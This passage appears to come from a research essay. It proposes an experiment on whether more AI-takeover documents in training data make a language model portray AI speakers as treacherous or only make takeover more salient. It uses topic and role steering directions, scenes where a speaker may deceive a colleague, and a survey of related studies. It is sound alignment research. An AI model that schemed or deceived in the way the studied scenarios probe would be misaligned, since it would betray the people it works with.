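Researchers could train two copies of one base-model checkpoint on the same amount of extra text, with documents about AI takeover making up perhaps 0.1% of the text for one copy and 1% for the other. In both sets of takeover documents, the same proportion would have an AI as the speaker, and the AIs and humans would behave badly equally often. Otherwise, a difference between the copies might come from who raises the subject or how the characters behave.

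The researchers would then extract two directions from the shared checkpoint. The topic direction would be the average activation on texts about takeover minus the average on texts about other subjects, with the same mix of speakers in both sets. The role direction would be the average activation for AI speakers minus the average for human speakers, with the same mix of subjects. Using the same two directions in both copies avoids confusing a change in the model with a change in the direction. Reusing them seems workable, since persona vectors from early checkpoints still steer later ones.

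If the two directions overlap, one can remove the overlap. Let t be the topic direction, scaled to a length of 1, and r the role direction. Then

r′ = r − (r · t) t

is the part of the role direction at right angles to the topic. In the example with crime and cruelty, this would turn (3, 4) into (0, 4). The correction could remove too much, because an interest in takeover may be part of what the model has learned about AI characters. It would therefore be best to run the test with both r and r′.

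With the topic direction, the model would write as an AI assistant, a newspaper columnist and a harbour master, each clearly identified in the prompt. With the role direction, it would continue scenes about takeover, gardening and tax returns in which the speaker's identity is left open and someone has a chance to deceive a colleague. In every case, the researchers would count how often takeover comes up and, separately, how often the speaker does something bad. For each direction d, role r and topic t, the effect of steering on bad acts is

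effect(d, r, t) = rate of bad acts with steering − rate without it

and the effect on mentions of takeover has the same form.

If the higher frequency only makes takeover more salient, the topic direction should increase mentions of takeover more easily in the copy with more takeover documents, for all three speakers, including the harbour master. The role direction should have about the same effect on bad acts in both copies. If the extra documents have strengthened the model's expectation that AIs are treacherous, the role direction should increase bad acts more in the copy with more takeover documents, even in scenes about gardening. Both could happen, in which case measuring the size of each effect would be more informative than choosing between them.

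Steering tests should include random directions of the same length, to measure how much any disturbance affects behavior. The copies should also be compared at a similar loss, because steering at the same nominal strength can raise their loss by different amounts, as the toxicity results show. A third copy could be trained on just as many takeover documents, but ones in which the AIs behave well, as in the experiments with opposite messages.

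No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the full test, but some have run parts of it. Li and colleagues varied frequency, and OpenAI compared answers to the same questions from two speakers. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) comes closest to separating role from topic. It extracted two directions for each occupation, one from answers within the occupation's field and one from answers outside it. The two directions for the same occupation had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 in a Qwen model, compared with 0.37 for different occupations. In a Llama model, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55.

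A model playing a nurse therefore seems to still represent that role to some extent when the conversation turns to car repairs. This is good evidence that role directions capture more than topic, though in Llama, directions for different occupations also had a lot in common. The comparison covers the model's representations but not its behavior, and nobody varied how often the occupations appeared in the training text.

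Compute should not be a serious obstacle to the full test. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in less than 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, although a model with a billion parameters may be too weak to portray a schemer convincingly. Starting with the larger models that Tice and colleagues released would be quicker, but only for trying out the steering, because their filtering changed how AIs were portrayed as well as how often they appeared.
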